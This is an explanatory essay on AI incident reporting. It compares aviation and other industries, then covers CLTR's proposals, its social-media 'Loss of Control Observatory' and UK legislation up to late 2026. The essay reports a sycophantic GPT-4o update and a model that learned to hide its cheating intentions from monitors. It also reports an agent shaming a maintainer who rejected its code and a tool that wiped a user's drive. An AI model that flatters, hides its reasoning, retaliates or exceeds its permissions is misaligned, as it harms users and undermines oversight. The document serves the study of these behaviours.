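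In medicine too, reports miss most incidents. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (BMJ, 2007) reviewed the case notes of 1,006 admissions to one NHS hospital and compared them with the hospital's incident reports. Together, the two sources revealed 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54. Of the 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient, the reporting system had recorded six. The study is old and covers only one hospital, but such a wide gap is hard to attribute to local habits.

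### Nine industries compared

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines what AI could borrow from a wider set of nine industries with established reporting in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim built a framework of seven design dimensions from the literature, used it to classify selected reporting systems, and looked for common practices. The table lists the dimensions, with ASRS and Yellow Card as examples.

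| Dimension | Options | ASRS | Yellow Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Patients, clinicians and companies, to the MHRA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Suspected harm |
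| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for companies only |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and disclosure | Disclosure and regulatory action |

Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. An AI reporting system that collected only reports of serious harm might miss most of the evidence. They suggest letting employees, users and outsiders report near misses, usually voluntarily, and note broad agreement that nobody should punish people for reporting their own near misses.

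They found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, and they stress that the threshold must be clear. When the US road safety regulator was vague about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers denied that the problems were safety-related, and in one case a carmaker later recalled cars for the same fault. For severe AI incidents, they suggest a short initial notice that the company can add to after investigating.

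Wei and Heim's advice on who should receive reports complicates Shaffer Shane's choice of DSIT. Regulators usually receive mandatory reports because they can act on them. People reporting voluntarily are more likely to trust a body without powers to punish, and such a body has less reason to avoid collecting bad news about its own work. Wei and Heim therefore think a government that wants both learning and accountability may need more than one system. Although DSIT is not a safety regulator, it makes the policies that the reports might discredit, so it may still have a reason to avoid collecting them.

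Wei and Heim chose industries where incident reporting was already well established, so their cases illustrate how to run a reporting system but not whether industries with reporting are safer than those without it. They state that they did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis.

### Whether reporting itself reduced harm

Flying became far safer while ASRS and CHIRP were operating, but engines also became more reliable, airlines trained crews differently and cockpits gained collision warnings. NASA says its reports contributed to some of these changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight, but concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". A report about the Gipper charts, for example, led to the removal of a real hazard, but nobody can say whether that hazard would ever have caused a collision.

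Evidence from cybersecurity comes closer to measuring the effect of reporting. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data even when the thief also took the key, and complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in those that closed the loophole. Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm. The mechanism also probably differs from the one in aviation, since companies may have improved their security to avoid having breaches to report, without anyone learning much from the reports.

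In medicine, the benefit of incident reporting depends heavily on the response to reports. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) finds that reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standardised corrective actions. The NHS has had plenty of reports, but HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, observes that incidents keep happening across healthcare organisations. It contrasts healthcare with industries such as aviation and nuclear power that manage safety in a structured way. Reporting can fairly be called "proven" as a way to find hazards, but the record mostly shows it used alongside other safety measures, and there is little evidence that isolates its own effect on harm.

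### Carrying the model over to AI

The argument from aviation is strongest where many organisations build on the same language model, because they are then in much the same position as the two airlines flying into Dulles in 1974. Investigators could study near misses before a disaster happened, and a confidential channel would let an engineer report a fault that a manager preferred to ignore. These benefits don't depend on AI resembling an aircraft, but several differences between the two could make reporting work less well.

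Aviation has a legal list of reportable events, while AI has no agreed definition of an incident. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that a regulator can still begin with a short list of severe events and revise it regularly. California did this with its data breach law, adding biometric identifiers once they became a concern. This is a sensible way to start, but a short list will miss the novel harms that Shaffer Shane most wanted to find. Gailmard and colleagues would catch those through voluntary reports, which brings back the problem of under-reporting.

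How much underreporting would affect AI depends on whether people can recognise an incident. The longer version of Wei and Heim's study cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported, while roughly the same share of drug reactions goes unreported. A dented wing or a bird's remains make a collision obvious, but a doctor whose patient develops a rash has to suspect the drug before reporting it. Many AI harms are similarly hard to recognise. For example, a rejected job applicant may not know that software sorted the applications.

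Even a recognised failure can be hard to explain. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only hypothesise that several changes that looked good separately had caused harm together. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and records of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can test possible causes. The paper groups these causes into the system's design, the circumstances of its use, and errors in how the agent perceived, reasoned or acted. A log is less conclusive than a flight recorder, however, because an agent's written reasoning, one of the most useful records, may not reveal its intentions. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which a model penalised during training for thinking about cheating learned to hide the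 intention.

The AI supply chain also has many more participants than a typical flight. The company that trained a model, the firm that adapted it and the clinic that bought the adapted version may each know part of what happened. Pesticides pose a similar problem, so US authorities gather information from farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and several agencies. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. Several channels can therefore work if someone coordinates them. Wei and Heim cite US cybersecurity as a warning, with 22 federal agencies imposing at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

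The speed at which developers replace AI models is a further difficulty. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, while a developer may replace a model before an investigator has finished examining it. US road safety officials have already faced this problem with self-driving software, and they require crash data within one day, according to Gailmard and colleagues. A fast first report helps only if the developer also keeps the old version and its settings, since otherwise nobody can reproduce the fault.

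Legal exposure may be the hardest difference to overcome. Companies that expect a lawsuit may keep fewer records, in which case even a strict reporting duty would yield little information. Doctors also worry about legal exposure. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the reports were protected from use in court. ASRS addresses this worry with its waiver, but the waiver protects individuals who made an honest mistake. Extending it to a company would be a much larger concession, because the company may have knowingly released a risky product.

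A reporting system copied from aviation may also go unused. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and disclose little about their models. They add that labour unions helped run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions. A channel like CHIRP would avoid part of this problem because employees can use it without their company's consent, though an engineer at a small AI laboratory is easier to identify than one flight attendant among thousands.

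## Emergency preparedness and UK policy since 2024

CLTR returned to the subject with *Preparing for AI security incidents*, a report on what the government could do in the first hours of an AI emergency. CLTR's publication list, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AI*, dates it to 30 September 2025. TIME, which saw the report before publication, named its author as Shaffer Shane, by then CLTR's director of AI policy. The report contains 34 proposals that CLTR hoped ministers would include in their promised AI bill.

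### The 2025 report

CLTR modelled its framework on the UK's approach to biological security and drew on the Covid pandemic as a lesson in preparing for unlikely but very damaging events. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists its four objectives:

- Anticipation: the government obtains information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for different scenarios.
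- Prevention: the government and companies manage the threats they already know about, in proportion to the risk.
- Preparation: officials regularly test how the whole of society would respond, and leading AI companies take part.
- Response: the government has strong legal powers to make AI companies act fast during an incident.

The last objective needs new legislation. CLTR wanted AI companies to have a legal duty to report serious incidents to the government. It also wanted the government to have emergency powers to obtain information from the companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models.

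Suppose a company finds that criminals are using its model to shut down hospital networks. The company would have to tell the government. Officials could then demand the records that show which hospitals are at risk, order the company to block the criminals' accounts and, if that failed, restrict the model itself. They would have rehearsed this with the company, so both sides would already know whom to contact. Shaffer Shane told TIME that, as things stood, officials would be relying on laws 20 or 50 years old and might pull levers that were "not really attached to anything".

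The reporting duty fills the biggest gap in the 2024 paper, whose three steps put no obligation on companies. In other respects the later report is narrower. It deals with security incidents, such as attacks on infrastructure, and the duty, as Whittaker describes it, covers only serious ones, so it would probably leave out stopped benefit payments and most near misses. In 2024 Shaffer Shane mainly wanted officials to learn from incident reports, while under the 2025 proposal an incident report would trigger an emergency response.

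TIME contrasted CLTR's approach with the EU's regulation of individual models, which critics in Silicon Valley and Washington accuse of stifling innovation. Shaffer Shane reasoned that a country without such rules will have "more dangerous models more widely deployed" than it would like, and has to prepare for that.

The emergency powers have a practical weakness. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, beyond the reach of UK law, and that open-weight models are difficult to control after release. An order could work against a company with staff and customers in Britain, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. It could also cause harm, since a hospital may depend on the model that officials want to switch off. These problems are a good argument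 for narrow orders and frequent rehearsals, but a weaker one for having no powers at all.

One MP has proposed an amendment that would give ministers a "kill switch" for data centres as a last resort, and described it in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). This is a blunter measure than CLTR's idea of directing the company. CLTR's approach seems more useful where the company can be made to obey, because switching off a British data centre would not stop a model running in Virginia.

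### Looking for incidents on social media

With no reporting duty in place, CLTR looked for incidents in public posts. In February 2026 it published a prototype of its Loss of Control Observatory, which searches for cases of AI systems acting outside human oversight. AISI funds the project, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) set out the method that April in *Scheming in the wild*. They define scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users do not share. Laboratory experiments had produced such behaviour, but critics said the test conditions were artificial or even encouraged it. The researchers wanted evidence from ordinary use, and wanted it faster than news-based databases or legal reporting could supply it, because an emergency team may need it within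 hours.

The study's search covered posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. It returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. These are posts that passed a deliberately lenient first screening, although they are called "transcripts" in the abstract.

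A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence of scheming out of nine. Only 895 posts scored five or more. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The 698 incidents include "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly acting against a user's wishes, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted because it might be a precursor to scheming. About three-quarters of the incidents, 516, received the minimum score of five. That score means scheming is a better explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. No incident scored nine, and one scored eight. In that case, an AI agent offered code to a widely used software project, and when the volunteer who maintained the project rejected the code, the agent published a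 blog post shaming the volunteer.

The researchers found no catastrophe, and most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Some cases were worse. In one, a user asked a coding tool to clear a cache, and it wiped their entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the tool misinterpreted the instruction, which sounds like the kind of ordinary mistake their scoring was supposed to exclude.

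The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion of AI doesn't fully explain the increase. The scoring model also stayed the same. But the researchers acknowledge that people may have been using more agents, which can do more damage than chatbots, or may have become better at posting good evidence. Like the OECD's count, theirs can't be used to calculate a rate.

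The researchers checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored the posts independently, with an agreement of 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Claude's agreement with the experts' joint score was 0.77. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the test posts to include examples of each behaviour. In the real stream, only about one screened post in 200 qualified, so even a small error rate could add many false incidents.

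People can also exaggerate in public posts. Screenshots, unlike shared conversation links, are easy to fake, and a genuine screenshot may leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. The scoring model was instructed to give lower scores to jokes, advertisements and doubtful claims. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some false reports will remain and compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, where individual reports are also unverified.

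The incidents missing from the posts may matter more. If an agent deceives its user successfully, the user won't know there is anything to post about. Companies have reasons not to publicise their own failures, and X's users are not typical of people who use AI. The method would also be poor at detecting an incident like the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running those agents in an internal test. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent agent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

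In August the Observatory reported more than 300 incidents for July, nearly double the June figure, and The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) relayed the Observatory's call for AI companies to monitor and disclose serious cases. The rise is less dramatic when compared with the earlier study, because unless CLTR had changed how it counts, the June figure must have been well below the 319 incidents of February and March, so the numbers had fallen before they rose. The OECD's automated monitor then stored the news story as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

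### The promised AI bill and the end of DSIT

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month contained a similar commitment, and on 26 July the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, repeated that the government would bring forward AI legislation (PoliticsHome, *The stakes are too high*, 2025). Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, confirms that by October 2026 the government had still not introduced the legislation for which CLTR had written its 34 proposals.

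Ministers gained some powers through the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that ministers had not used these powers. The government generally kept to its context-based approach, repeating in an April 2026 answer published on Parallel Parliament that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

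That answer came from DSIT, the department to which Shaffer Shane had addressed all three recommendations, and is one of the department's last records. DSIT seems to have disappeared in a reorganisation that summer. By 4 September, when the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, Narayan's posts were in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department's title includes digital policy.

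### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Because there was no AI bill, people who wanted AI incident reporting turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The bill already required operators to report incidents. Critics objected that it did not take AI into account, and MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported the same complaint from senior lawmakers.

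According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, the bill could miss important AI incidents because it measured significance by quantities such as the number of users affected and the area covered. An AI system that fails in an unexpected way may be a serious warning even if it affects few people. A second objection in the evidence was that nothing required anyone to share incident data with AISI, which cannot recognise patterns in incidents it does not know about.

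The MP Iqbal Mohamed proposed amendments to fix this, which a Commons committee debated on 5 February 2026. According to the transcript in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), operators would have had to give details of any autonomous or adaptive machine-learning system involved in an incident. They would also have had to report kinds of failure new to their sector, even if someone had prevented the effects. The national team that receives the reports would have had 72 hours to pass relevant technical information to AISI.

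Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, opposed the amendments. He said the bill was "technology-agnostic" and named no other risk factor for reporting, so singling out AI would give it undue priority. Ben Spencer, who had moved the amendments for the opposition without fully supporting them, withdrew them. The minister had a point about consistency, but his objection is weak. A law can treat all technologies alike and still require operators to report which one failed, which they could often do in a few lines.

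### From the summer's incidents to the October announcement

After the Hugging Face breach in July, House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan in September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). Narayan (2026), writing to a different committee on 23 September, said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

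On 12 October, Narayan (2026) gave a more definite answer in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament. He said the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber bill's regime against AI cyber attacks and loss of control. It would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and at how to understand AI incidents well enough to share lessons. He had rejected amendments with much the same aim eight months earlier.

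Narayan also announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, drawn up with the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The plans resemble the response part of CLTR's 2025 framework, but Narayan's statement does not mention CLTR, and Rough describes them as a reaction to the summer's incidents. AISI's funding of the Observatory shows that it works with CLTR, but not that CLTR shaped the policy.

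The announcement committed the government to examining the question but created no duty. Ministers still had to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the hospital and utility operators who would do the reporting. Unless ministers extend the regime to AI developers, it would cover an agent that misbehaves in a water company's systems but might not cover one that escapes from a laboratory.

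### The November committee report

In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to assess the proposed protections against evidence about how companies test for safety and report incidents. At the inquiry's first hearing, on 13 October, the committee took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from current representatives of four AI companies.

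The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting as the sixth of ten gaps in the UK's framework and makes recommendations on all ten. The committee notes that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. It argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or that the company will act if AISI judges a model less safe than the company does.

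Several of the other gaps affect reporting. Whistleblowers have too little protection, controls on models that companies use internally are weak, and the government has no power to halt a deployment. The committee thought no single law would cover all this and asked ministers for a strategy for how existing, proposed and new legislation would fit together. Governments normally reply to committee reports within two months, so a reply is due in January 2027. The cyber bill was still in the House of Lords in October, which left time for ministers or peers to add a reporting duty.

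### What became of the three recommendations

Shaffer Shane thought the first step, reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI, would be the easiest. AISI provides one good example of a public body doing something similar. It published a detailed technical report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during routine cyber testing, which the technology consultancy Public Digital praises in *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026). But that was a single report on a test, whereas Shaffer Shane wanted a standing system for public services. Narayan's October statement includes no such system and does not mention ATRS. It is unclear whether ATRS now covers incidents in any form.

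The second step was for the government to ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. Parliament has done much of this work instead. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes many regulators that each handle some AI harms, with no single body to coordinate them. Neither inquiry replaces asking every regulator which AI incidents it already hears about, and there is no public sign that ministers have done so. The consultation promised in October comes closest, but it concerns essential services and would leave out harm from AI companions or unfair exam marks.

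The third step has progressed furthest, though not in DSIT. Several bodies are now responsible for responding to incidents involving AI agents, and in October they were still developing their plans. Narayan's statement mentions neither a database of regulators' reports nor the Central AI Risk Function, where Shaffer Shane had suggested placing the new staff. The closest equivalent to the pilot database is the Observatory, which AISI pays for and CLTR runs, using posts from X.
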